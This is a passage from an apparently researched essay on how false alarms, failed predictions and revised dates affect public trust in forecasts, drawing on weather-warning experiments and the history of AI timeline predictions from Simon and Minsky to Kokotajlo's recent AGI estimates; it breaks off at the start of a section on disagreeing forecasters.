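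*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) concludes that very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, but that lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Telling players the chance of freezing worked better. Among players who got the best advice, this forecast raised the compliance score from 1.11 to 1.20 and reduced the expected cost of a night from about $1,050 to $991. Their trust also rose from 2.4 to 2.8, though this difference could be due to chance.

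LeClerc thinks the percentage helps because people differ in how much risk they will accept and want to decide for themselves. The percentage may also make a false alarm look less like a mistake. When a player is told only to salt the roads and the night stays warm, the advice seems wrong. A player who also sees a 25% chance of freezing already knows that most such nights will stay warm.

### False alarms outside the laboratory

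The game can't show how much false alarms matter in a real emergency, because a student who ignores the computer loses a few dollars at most. Someone who ignores a hurricane warning may die, while someone who obeys it has to leave home, pay for somewhere to stay and perhaps lose wages. The field studies that LeClerc reviews have mixed results. Baker (1991) found that most people who had evacuated unnecessarily for a hurricane would evacuate again. Burnside (2006) found that past false alarms often contributed to people's decisions to stay. Dow and Cutter (1998) suggested that people care less about false alarms than about their own situation, which they feel official warnings don't take into account.

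Part of the disagreement may come from what the researchers could observe. A resident who stays home may blame the last false alarm because it sounds like a good reason, when the real obstacle is not having a car. Even when many people ignore warnings, false alarms may not be the cause. LeClerc cites a study of tornado warnings between 2009 and 2011 by Nagele and Trainor (2012), in which people inside the warned area were no more likely to seek shelter than people outside it. Those inside may have been tired of false alarms, but they may also have looked outside and seen no tornado, or never heard the warning.

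An experiment with farmers gives clearer evidence that false alarms can reduce what people will pay for forecasts. Surendra, Cole and Harigaya (2025), in *Weathering Climate Change*, gave farmers probabilistic weather forecasts in games that imitated real decisions and rewarded good choices. Farmers who experienced false alarms did worse in later rounds. They were also willing to pay less for a real weather forecast service, under rules that made it in their interest to state the most they would pay.

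This result suggests that giving forecasts as percentages isn't enough to prevent a loss of trust. The forecasts were already probabilistic, and false alarms still damaged the farmers' opinion of them. Surendra and colleagues also tried brief interventions to improve the farmers' understanding of probability and draw their attention to climate change, but these had limited benefits, and false alarms weakened them.

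### When an AI disaster doesn't happen

None of these experiments used forecasts about AI. If the results carry over, a forecaster who calls human-level AI by 2030 "unlikely" will lose more credibility if it arrives by then than one who gives it a 20% chance, even if both mean the same thing. The forecaster who said "unlikely" will also get more credit if it doesn't arrive.

The same wording effect could hurt the credibility of people who warn of disasters. The median researcher in Grace and colleagues' survey gave a 5% chance to a disaster on the scale of human extinction. Someone who gives that forecast expects the disaster not to happen. If it doesn't, the forecast hasn't failed, just as a forecast of a 5% chance of rain doesn't fail when the day is dry. But the phrase "a 5% chance of extinction" draws attention to extinction. Years later, people may remember the warning about extinction,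 forget the percentage, and count the forecast as a false alarm.

When a forecast gives a disaster a small chance, the absence of that disaster is very weak evidence against the forecast. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction by 2050 a 5% chance and another gives it 0.1%, a fiftyfold difference. If 2050 passes safely, a reader who had found them equally credible should lower the chance that the first estimate is the right one only from 50% to 49%.

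Calls for action are different from forecasts. If a campaigner cites the 5% and asks governments to restrict AI, and no disaster follows, the warning will be a false alarm in the same sense as an unnecessary recommendation to salt the roads, but it may still have been good advice. In LeClerc and Joslyn's game, 64% of the recommendations under the best rule were false alarms, because a missed freeze cost five times as much as salt. For a much worse disaster, precautions could be worthwhile at a much lower probability, and nearly all justified warnings would then be false alarms. Whether a particular restriction is worthwhile also depends on its cost and on how much it would reduce the danger, and both are harder to establish than the price of salt.

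Forecasters were also easier to judge fairly in the salting game than they are likely to be in the real world. Salt doesn't change the temperature, so players could check every morning whether they had needed it. If an AI company finds a dangerous fault in a model and repairs it, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so a warning that prevented a disaster looks just like a false alarm. Forecasts of human extinction are the extreme case, because anyone alive to judge them will see that extinction hasn't happened and may conclude that the forecaster was wrong.

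## What do people remember of earlier predictions about AI?

Sceptics often respond to new AI forecasts by citing old ones that failed. No survey seems to have asked the public which AI predictions they remember, so the best evidence is the small set that journalists, historians and critics keep quoting. Some of these predictions were as confident as their reputation suggests. Others included a condition or a doubt that people omit when repeating them, and the supposed author of one denied making it.

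### Simon and Minsky

On 14 November 1957, the economist Herbert Simon spoke at a banquet for operations researchers in Pittsburgh. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), the published version of the talk, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition", would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. It also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or "qualitative statements".

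The predictions, reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), include no probabilities or date ranges. The chess prediction came true after 40 years instead of ten, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The others are harder to score, because people can disagree about which theorems are important and which music is good. Simon never conceded much. In an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

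Simon's most quoted prediction is that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". It comes from a 1960 essay, though many writers date it to a 1965 reprint. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions to their sources for the funder Open Philanthropy, points out that people who quote it usually leave out the next sentence. There, Simon expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was talking about human-level AI.

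*Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) quotes Herbert Simon as expecting machines that could take over "any and all human functions in organizations" in "much less than twenty-five years". But Simon qualified this by considering which jobs employers would choose to automate. If computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, a company gains most by replacing the bookkeepers. Simon was wrong about what machines would be able to do by 1980, but he did not predict that nobody would have a job.

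In 1961 Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, then aged 33, said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. By 1967 he had become more confident, and was "convinced" that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

In a 1970 Life magazine article, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky making an even bolder prediction, that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". Minsky denied it at the time and later called the quotation made up. Muehlhauser lists good reasons to doubt Darrach, who also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described a robot as fit to explore the moon when it could barely travel down a straight corridor. Minsky remembered sharing a colleague's joke that an intelligent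 machine would take between four and four hundred years. But the earliest record of this that Muehlhauser found dates from 1981, so we can't be sure what Minsky believed in 1970.

### Qualifications that disappeared

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five cases, including the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI got its name. The workshop's organisers wrote that a carefully chosen group could make "a significant advance" on one or more problems in AI in one summer. This was optimistic, but much less absurd than what people often say the organisers expected, which was to solve AI in that time.

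Scholars drop qualifications too. In 1950, Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would fool an average questioner at least 30% of the time in a five-minute conversation. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) mentions the 30% on its first page, but on the next it restates the prediction as "An AI will pass the Turing test by 2000".

The anonymous website Boys Who Cried AI collects missed predictions. One entry is from the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1993 that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist "within thirty years". The site counts this as wrong because the thirty years ended in 2023. But in the same essay, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, and that range still has more than four years left.

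Few people quote the early forecasts that stated their uncertainty. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which means it would arrive between 1972 and 1989. This assumed that somebody would build one within a hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. His forecast was similar in form to a modern AI timeline, but it was wrong, and by 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years.

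A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists is just as obscure. According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. The famous optimists were therefore a poor guide to what their colleagues thought. Muehlhauser suggests that the doubters may have had less reason to write their views down.

### Radiologists and self-driving cars

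In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, but added, "It might be ten years." People who retell the prediction usually leave out the ten years. They also tend to turn his claim that deep learning would outperform radiologists into a claim that the profession would disappear, though his advice to stop training them encouraged that reading.

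Radiologists are still in demand. In May 2025, the New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic had 55% more of them than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His longer, ten-year deadline expires in late 2026. Software can already match radiologists at some tasks, but a radiologist also consults with other doctors, performs procedures and takes responsibility for the diagnosis.

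Retellings of Elon Musk's predictions about self-driving cars leave out little, because the predictions had few qualifications. In December 2015 he expected complete autonomy in about two years. In April 2019 he said that "next year for sure" Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road. His only caveat was that regulators might not approve them everywhere. Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car to monitor it. Since Musk has repeated similar predictions for a decade, his record is much stronger evidence about the reliability of his future dates than a single miss would be.

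### Predictions that AI would be slower

People have also underestimated AI. In July 1997, two months after Deep Blue's victory, the New York Times quoted the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a fan of the board game Go, as saying that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at it, "maybe even longer". Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol less than 19 years later.

Some more recent forecasts were numerical. In 2021, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts from people who competed for prizes. They expected the best AI score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, to be about 13% by June 2022, but it was 50%. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. Systems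 from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Participants also underestimated progress on three other AI tests, so bad luck is not a very convincing explanation.

The same experts can underestimate AI progress on some tasks and overestimate it on others. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares AI researchers' forecasts from 2016 with what had happened by 2023. The article estimates that AI could write code for standard sorting algorithms in 2021, five years before the researchers' median date, and could answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert in 2022, four years before their median date. But the researchers also expected AI to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020 and to fold laundry as well as the best humans by 2021, and neither had happened by 2023.

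Underestimates probably get less attention for several reasons. A prediction that something will happen by 1967 gives critics a date on which to declare it wrong, while "not for a very long time" does not. A prediction of slow progress fails when a machine does something remarkable, and newspapers then write about the machine rather than the prediction. A forecast of 13% on a mathematics test is also a much less interesting story to retell than a promise of a million robotaxis.

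In 1958 the mathematician Richard Bellman attacked Simon and Newell's four predictions in *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell*, which has an ironic rule for would-be prophets: "Never make negative predictions." He seems to have thought that optimists would keep their reputations, but in AI the people remembered for being wrong are mostly optimists. Simon and Newell had to defend themselves at once, and their *Letter to the Editor—Reply* (1958) summarises his charge as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist".

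### An analysis of 95 predictions

Armstrong and Sotala tried to replace anecdotes with a systematic record, using a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the prediction was a range. Gaps of fifty years between experts' predictions were common.

Armstrong and Sotala's paper is best known for the finding that experts predict human-level AI will arrive in 15 to 25 years, no matter when they make the prediction. The evidence for this was modest. Of the 62 predictions that the paper attributes to experts, 21 (34%) were between 16 and 25 years ahead, compared with 13 of 33 (39%) for non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those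 of non-experts and from past failures.

The comparison with non-experts rests on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the database had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person reached a prediction, so people such as Ray Kurzweil appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Both men accepted the correction. When Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by profession, 54% of those from people working specifically on artificial general intelligence were 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers.

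AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* describes a subtler problem with the comparison with past failures. A prediction can only fail once its date has passed, so a collection of failures will contain too many short-range predictions. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, ten people predicted human-level AI in 10 years, ten in 20 years and ten in 30 years. By 2012, with no such AI, all 30 of the ten-year predictions have failed, but only 20 of the twenty-year ones and 10 of the thirty-year ones. Ten-year predictions are then half of the failures, although they were only a third of all the predictions.

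People who remember AI forecasting through its failures have a biased sample, even if they remember those failures accurately. But there is still reason to doubt the forecasters. AI Impacts found that predictions from before and after 2000 were spread over very similar numbers of years, which is a bad sign for the later predictions if the earlier methods didn't work. All six public predictions from before 1980 in its edited version of the database were also more optimistic than the typical later one.

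### Why failures look obvious afterwards

Psychologists use the term hindsight bias for people's tendency to remember their predictions as closer to the known outcome than they were. Before Richard Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked Israeli students to estimate the chances of various results, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Some time after the visits, they unexpectedly asked the students to recall their estimates. The students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not.

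Knowing the outcome also affects what people think others could have foreseen. In a related experiment that Fischhoff published in 1975, students read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who didn't know the result put the chance of a British victory at about 34% on average. Those who were told that the British had won, and were asked how likely this had been beforehand, said about 57%.

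If memory of AI predictions works the same way, someone who found Hinton's claim quite plausible in 2016 may now remember doubting it, and may think that Hinton should have known better. Hindsight bias should also hide underestimates. A person who never expected computers to write essays may now feel that it was inevitable, which would help explain why people so rarely mention their own underestimates. Neither effect has been tested with AI predictions.

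### One broadcast in 1987

People remember some failed predictions because they make a good story. At lunchtime on 15 October 1987, the BBC weather forecaster Michael Fish mentioned a woman who had heard that a hurricane was on the way, and told viewers not to worry because there wasn't one. He also said it would become very windy, but expected the worst of the wind further south. That night, a violent storm, though not technically a hurricane, killed 18 people in Britain and blew down about 15 million trees. Broadcasters have replayed the clip ever since, usually without the part about the wind, and it appeared in the opening ceremony of the 2012 London Olympics.

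A 1973 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman shows how such cases can distort a person's idea of the whole record. People listened to a list of 39 names, which in one version had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men. When asked whether the list had more men or more women, about 80% of participants chose the sex with the more famous names, which was the smaller group. They judged how common something was by how easily examples came to mind. Someone who can name three notorious AI predictions and no ordinary ones could overestimate the failure rate in the same way.

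The comparison with weather forecasting is limited because British viewers could weigh Fish's mistake against a new forecast every day, and most of those were reasonably good. People who remember Simon's or Musk's failed predictions have few successful AI forecasts to weigh against them, so a vivid failure may count for more.

### The disaster that didn't happen in 2000

A warning can also look mistaken in hindsight because people acted on it. Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so 2000 looked the same as 1900. In the late 1990s, experts warned that banks, power stations and other systems might fail on 1 January 2000. Governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs, by common estimates, and very little went wrong. Many people now remember the year-2000 problem as a panic over nothing.

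People still disagree about how much the repairs mattered. Sceptics such as the economist John Quiggin note that countries and small businesses that did little to prepare had few serious problems, which suggests that fixing faults as they appeared would have been much cheaper. Defenders of the repairs reply that these countries and businesses relied less on computers and benefited from software that others had already fixed. Engineers also found and fixed many real faults beforehand. Some of the work may have been essential and much of it excessive.

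Voters seem to give little credit for prevention. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) compared American election results with government spending on disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparation, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about 15 dollars of later damage. The study was about politicians, but a forecaster whose warning leads to good precautions could also get little credit.

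Simon, Hinton and Musk can't use this defence, because nobody prevented their predictions from coming true. It applies only to warnings of harm.

### From one forecaster to "AI experts"

Critics often use Simon's failed prediction as evidence against forecasters who were not born when he made it. This is fair only if those forecasters share a method or motive with him that leads them astray, rather than just a subject.

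Funders have judged AI research as a whole. Muehlhauser recounts that the US government cancelled all its funding for machine translation after a critical report in 1966, and that Britain ended support for AI research at all but two universities after another critical report in 1973. AI researchers came to fear a repeat. At a 1984 panel, Drew McDermott warned that excessive expectations could "eventually result in disaster", which he called an "AI Winter". But the funders were reacting to disappointing results as well as failed predictions, so these events don't show how much damage the predictions did.

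Writers still pass judgment on whole groups. Thompson (February 2026) used the words of his title, *Nobody Knows Anything*, to sum up what experts collectively know about the future of AI. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2025) blames "bad AI timelines" on Open Philanthropy and on effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good. He complains that their timelines were too *long*, so specialists, at least, do hold forecasts of slow progress against the people who made them.

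People also credit a whole group when some of its members predict correctly. As a journalist in 2015, Dylan Matthews criticised effective altruists for worrying about AI. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), he admits he was wrong and says he now trusts the people who predicted powerful AI over a decade ago "much, much more". He cites accurate recent forecasts by members of that community, whose main error was to underestimate AI companies' revenue. Matthews, who now works for the organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, calls his rule "a blunt heuristic". It has the same weakness as blaming everyone for Simon's error, because being right in 2015 that AI would matter is only modest evidence about whether a colleague's date for AGI is right.

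No study appears to have measured whether one AI forecaster's mistake reduces trust in another, or how remembered AI predictions affect trust in new ones. The nearest evidence is a study by Tobias Wingen and colleagues (2020), which found that people trusted psychology less after reading that many of its published findings had failed when other researchers repeated the experiments. Those participants learned about a widespread problem, whereas a reader who hears about one man's prediction from 1957 has much less reason to distrust other forecasters. We don't know whether readers make that distinction.

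### If nothing dramatic happens in 2027

Some people who worry about AI fear that 2027 will become the next famous failed prediction, because the year is in the title of the best-known scenario. They expect many readers to treat a modest chance of disaster as either no chance or a certainty. If 2027 passes without disaster, readers who took it as a certainty will feel misled and may dismiss later warnings, including those from forecasters who always expected AGI in the 2030s. The later median forecasts behind *AI 2027* won't prevent this if people leave them out when they repeat the prediction, as they did with Vinge's range.

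Most people may have forgotten the scenario by 2028, since the public forgets most predictions. The famous failures are a tiny fraction of the predictions that turned out wrong. Forgetting would protect later forecasters, though it would also mean the original warning had little lasting effect. But a few determined critics can keep a quotation in circulation, as they have with Simon's for more than sixty years.

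Another reply is that people will judge by what AI can visibly do. If AI has changed their work by the end of 2027, they may think the scenario was early but basically right, much as Hinton now describes his own prediction. If progress has clearly stalled, a scenario called *AI 2029* would have looked foolish too. This seems the stronger of the two replies, because people can see what AI does at work, while few will look up an old forecast. It is less reassuring about warnings of catastrophe, because AI could improve very quickly without causing large-scale harm, and people who watched that happen might take the capability forecasts more seriously but the warnings less seriously.

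## What happens when forecasters change their dates or disagree?

Forecasters can change a date for several reasons, and only some of them involve a mistake. Time may have passed, new evidence may have arrived, or the date may now refer to a different milestone. Some sceptics nonetheless claimed they had been right when Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project pushed back their dates for AGI in 2025.

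### A median that moves by itself

In the invented forecast of a programmer AI, the forecaster thought 2027 was 82% likely to pass without the AI. If it does, the median moves from 2030 to the end of 2031, and the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 falls from 52% to about 41% (34 ÷ 82).

The median can keep moving later for years. If arrival is equally likely at any time within a given year, the original median is in October 2030, a little under four years after the forecast. If the AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, the median is then four years away. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2028 either, the median moves to March 2033, slightly more than four years away. Someone who hears "about four years" three times may think the forecaster is dodging the question, even though the forecaster hasn't changed their mind.

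Since the fall to 41% was so likely, it may seem that the forecaster should have started with the lower number. But at the end of 2026 there was also an 18% chance that the AI would arrive within a year, which would have raised the chance of arrival by 2030 to 100%. The average of the two possibilities is the original forecast:

0.18 × 100% + 0.82 × 41.5% = 52%.

The expected change was zero because a likely fall of about 10 points balanced an unlikely rise of 48. The median date had no such balance. It had an 82% chance of moving later, and in the other 18% of cases the AI would have arrived, leaving nothing to forecast.

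A forecaster can also become less certain as time passes. An AI Futures Project author told a reader that another year of data should, on average, make the group more confident about its dates. But if the data pointed to later dates, the group might become less confident, because the remaining probability would spread over more years.

### Kokotajlo's dates since 2018

The AI Futures Project listed Kokotajlo's past median forecasts for AGI in its January 2026 post. The group now defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row of the table comes from the April update, in which Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that their medians for such an AI had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

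| When he made the forecast | Median for AGI | Note |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Estimated from a 30% chance by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | Estimated from a 40% chance by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | Date for a "point of no return" |
| August 2021 to early 2022 | 2029 | |
| December 2022 to January 2025 | 2027 | |
| February to April 2025 | 2028 | |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | |
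| November 2025 | Around 2030 | |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | Calculated from the reported shift |

The earliest rows are rough. Kokotajlo didn't state a median in 2018 or early 2020, so the group guessed one from the chance he gave for 2040. In November 2020 he gave a date for the point of no return, which might come before or after AGI, so some of the apparent drop from 2050 to 2030 may come from the change of milestone. Even so, his dates moved much further between 2018 and 2022 than they have since, and they moved earlier, whereas the change that made the news was a delay.

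The passage of time explains little of why Kokotajlo's forecast moved later in 2025. In April he still thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, so he can't have thought it very likely to arrive in the next nine months. The fact that it didn't arrive would probably have moved his median by only months, but the median moved by about two and a half years. In November he explained the change by saying that events seemed to be going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario.

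Slow progress can be evidence about when a milestone will arrive, even if nobody expected it yet. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the author had thought unusually fast progress in 2025 was quite plausible. When that didn't happen, the author lowered the estimated chance of full automation of AI research before 2028. The year's steady improvement was also a reason to think automation by 2033 more likely, but the author thought the reasons for longer timelines outweighed it.

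Kokotajlo also forecasts an earlier milestone, the automated coder. An AI company reaches it when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the April update, Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

Much of that change came from measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates how long a task AI can complete, measured by the time it would take a skilled person. Kokotajlo had thought this length was doubling every five and a half months, but better measurements supported his new estimate of every four. He also lowered his requirement for an automated coder, though this was mostly a matter of judgement. He had assumed it must be able to complete tasks that take a person three years, with an 80% success rate, and he cut this to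 one year because Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier and decided that its forecasts would start assuming that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Its documents had implied that the dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns, though some authors had been assuming that they didn't. Part of any difference between an April date and an August date could therefore come from the change in this assumption.

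The largest recent change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI itself was responsible for most of the increase. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported that even their most aggressive model had implied less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up from AI by then. They all now thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. A company with AI researchers of this kind would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up the AI ones. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%.

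The same update puts the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35–65%. If that range covers the authors' individual forecasts and Kokotajlo still expects AGI soonest, his median has probably returned to 2027, the year he gave from 2022 until early 2025.

The combined forecasts on Metaculus have followed a similar course over the longer term. The median date for the first general AI system was 2040 in November 2022, 2031 by December 2024, and November 2030 in the 2026 reading quoted earlier. Individual users also changed their minds. In 2020, Lifland's median for the platform's "weakly general" AI was 2041, while the combined median in the 2026 reading was September 2027. But a combined forecast can also move because different people are answering, even if nobody has changed their mind.

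### Do people trust a forecast that has changed?

Nobody appears to have tested how the public reacts when a forecaster changes a date for AI, but there is good evidence from weather forecasts. Weather services also worry about how people will react to changed forecasts. On a Wednesday in October 2016, forecasters in western Washington State warned of destructive winds that Saturday. By late Friday the danger was clearly decreasing, but they didn't immediately lower the public forecast. Saturday was windy but not extraordinarily so, and critics across the country called the forecast a gross exaggeration.

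*The Effect of Forecast Inconsistency and Explicit Uncertainty Estimates on Trust* (Burgeno, 2022) uses this case to show that forecasters may sacrifice accuracy to appear consistent. Burgeno and Susan Joslyn ran three experiments to test whether people trust consistent forecasts more. University students advised schools on whether to close because of snow. They saw one forecast of Wednesday's snowfall on Monday and another on Tuesday, made their decision, and then learned how much snow had fallen. They lost two points for closing a school and six for leaving it open when at least six inches fell. Students who kept enough points won a little money.

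Burgeno and Joslyn varied whether Tuesday's forecast matched Monday's and whether it matched the actual snowfall. Each student saw all four combinations. The table shows their average trust, rated on a six-point scale after they learned the outcome.

| Forecasts the students saw | Experiment 1 (363 students) | Experiment 2 (162) | Experiment 3 (158) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged from Monday to Tuesday | 3.21 | 3.32 | 3.40 |
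| Changed | 3.07 | 3.12 | 3.05 |
| Right on Tuesday | 3.35 | 3.42 | 3.45 |
| Wrong on Tuesday | 2.93 | 3.03 | 3.00 |
| Changed, and right on Tuesday | 3.25 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Unchanged, and wrong | 2.96 | 3.10 | 3.11 |

Changing a forecast reduced trust in all three experiments, but being wrong reduced it more. The last two rows show the choice forecasters often face when better information arrives. Students trusted a forecast that was corrected more than one that stayed wrong, although in the third experiment the difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

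The third experiment was also the fairest test of changes against errors. In the first, some of the changes were only one inch and didn't affect whether the forecast was above the six-inch threshold for closing a school. In the third, every change and every error was two inches and crossed the threshold. Changing the forecast reduced trust by 0.35 points, compared with 0.45 for being wrong. So a revision that alters what people should do may reduce trust in a forecaster nearly as much as an error does. Burgeno and Joslyn (2020), who published these experiments in *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, still advise forecasters not to sacrifice accuracy for consistency.

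The trust ratings that students gave *before* they knew the outcome may matter more for AI timelines, because people usually hear that an AI date has moved years before anyone can find out which date was better. In those ratings, changed forecasts scored between 0.14 and 0.32 points lower than unchanged ones. The loss of trust generally didn't build up when the same forecaster changed several forecasts in a row. That is encouraging for forecasters who revise often, but students who see a few snow forecasts in an hour may be more forgiving than people who follow an argument about AI for years.

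The students also made sensible use of the changes. An extra inch in Tuesday's forecast raised their snowfall estimate by about 0.8 inches, while an extra inch in Monday's raised it by about 0.1 inches at most. They understood that the new forecast was meant to replace the old one. In the second experiment, when Tuesday's forecast was four inches, they closed the school 23% of the time if Monday's forecast had been different and 9% if it had been the same. They seem to have taken the change as a sign that the weather was hard to predict.

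### Adding a probability

In the first experiment, half of the students also saw the chance of at least six inches of snow. Seeing it made no significant difference to their trust. But these probabilities were badly calibrated, because Burgeno and Joslyn had fixed the snowfall in advance. At least six inches fell half the time, whether the stated chance was 30% or 60%.

They corrected this in a fourth experiment, which used forecasts based on records of real storms and gave half of the participants reliable probabilities. According to *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users’ Trust*, adding probabilities reduced the loss of trust after inaccurate forecasts and helped people make better decisions. Surprisingly, people trusted forecasts more after the forecasts had changed, and probabilities strengthened this effect.

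The paper suggests that the changes alerted people to uncertainty and made them more cautious. Another possible explanation is how accurate the changed forecasts were. In the first three experiments, a changed forecast was no more likely to be right than an unchanged one. Real forecasts generally improve as the storm approaches, so participants in the fourth experiment may have learned that changes were improvements. If so, people will trust revisions more when they can see that past revisions made forecasts more accurate. The public has had few chances to see this with AGI because no forecast of its arrival date has yet proved right.

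### Expecting the next change

People also tend to expect a revised forecast to keep moving in the same direction. If the chance of an event has risen from 60% to 70%, they tend to think it will rise again. Psychologists call this the trend effect. *When probabilities change* (Hohle and Teigen, 2018) tested its limits in four studies, mostly with forecasts about the climate. The effect persisted when people first thought about why the forecast had changed, and even when the two forecasts came from different experts. It disappeared when people learned of an earlier forecast that broke the pattern, so that the chance had gone from 70% to 60% and back to 70%.

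Expecting another rise is usually a mistake. Suppose an expert has just raised the chance of AGI by 2035 from 60% to 70%, and already expects to say 80% next year. The expert already has the reasons for that expectation, and so should say 80% today. A forecast of 70% makes sense if the expert thinks next year's number is equally likely to be 60% or 80%. Similarly, the programmer forecast stayed at 52% because the forecaster had already accounted for the likely fall to 41%.

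A small move later in a median date is often predictable, since the passage of time alone can cause it. But a large delay doesn't mean that another will follow. In January 2026, someone who knew only that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030 might have expected it to reach 2032 or 2033, but in April it moved earlier. His full list of dates includes moves in both directions. If Hohle and Teigen's result carries over, people who saw the whole list would be less likely to expect a trend.

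The trend effect can still be a good guide when forecasters react too slowly. Lifland's median for AGI moved earlier five times in a row, from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, before moving later again. Several surprises could have caused this, but it also looks like someone correcting a large underestimate in small steps. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected slower progress. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd's own forecasts were also too low.

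Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has described his AGI forecasts in a way that could lead people to expect ever earlier dates. In December 2025 he thought AGI could be five to ten years away, and by May 2026 he was suggesting around 2030 or possibly sooner. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, he gave 2028 or 2029 in an interview that October and said, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." That remark is reasonable if he only meant that his dates had moved, but if he expected them to keep moving in the same direction, he should already have given an earlier date.

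The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is more critical of slow forecasters. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he argues that anyone who changed their forecast a lot because of METR's November report must have made a mistake before it. That doesn't follow, because someone who gives a result a 4% chance should be surprised about one time in 25, and a large change may then be right. His stronger argument in this case is that AI companies had been describing the acceleration for months. Lifland and colleagues also treat the surprise as a sign that something was wrong with their model, though they couldn't establish what.

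A forecaster can also lose credit for moving in the wrong direction. In Hohle and Teigen's fourth study, people who knew that an event had happened rated a forecast that had fallen from 50% to 40% as less accurate than a single forecast of 40%, even though the initial 50% was closer to the outcome. People seem to have judged the direction of the change as well as the final number.

### Two forecasters at the same time

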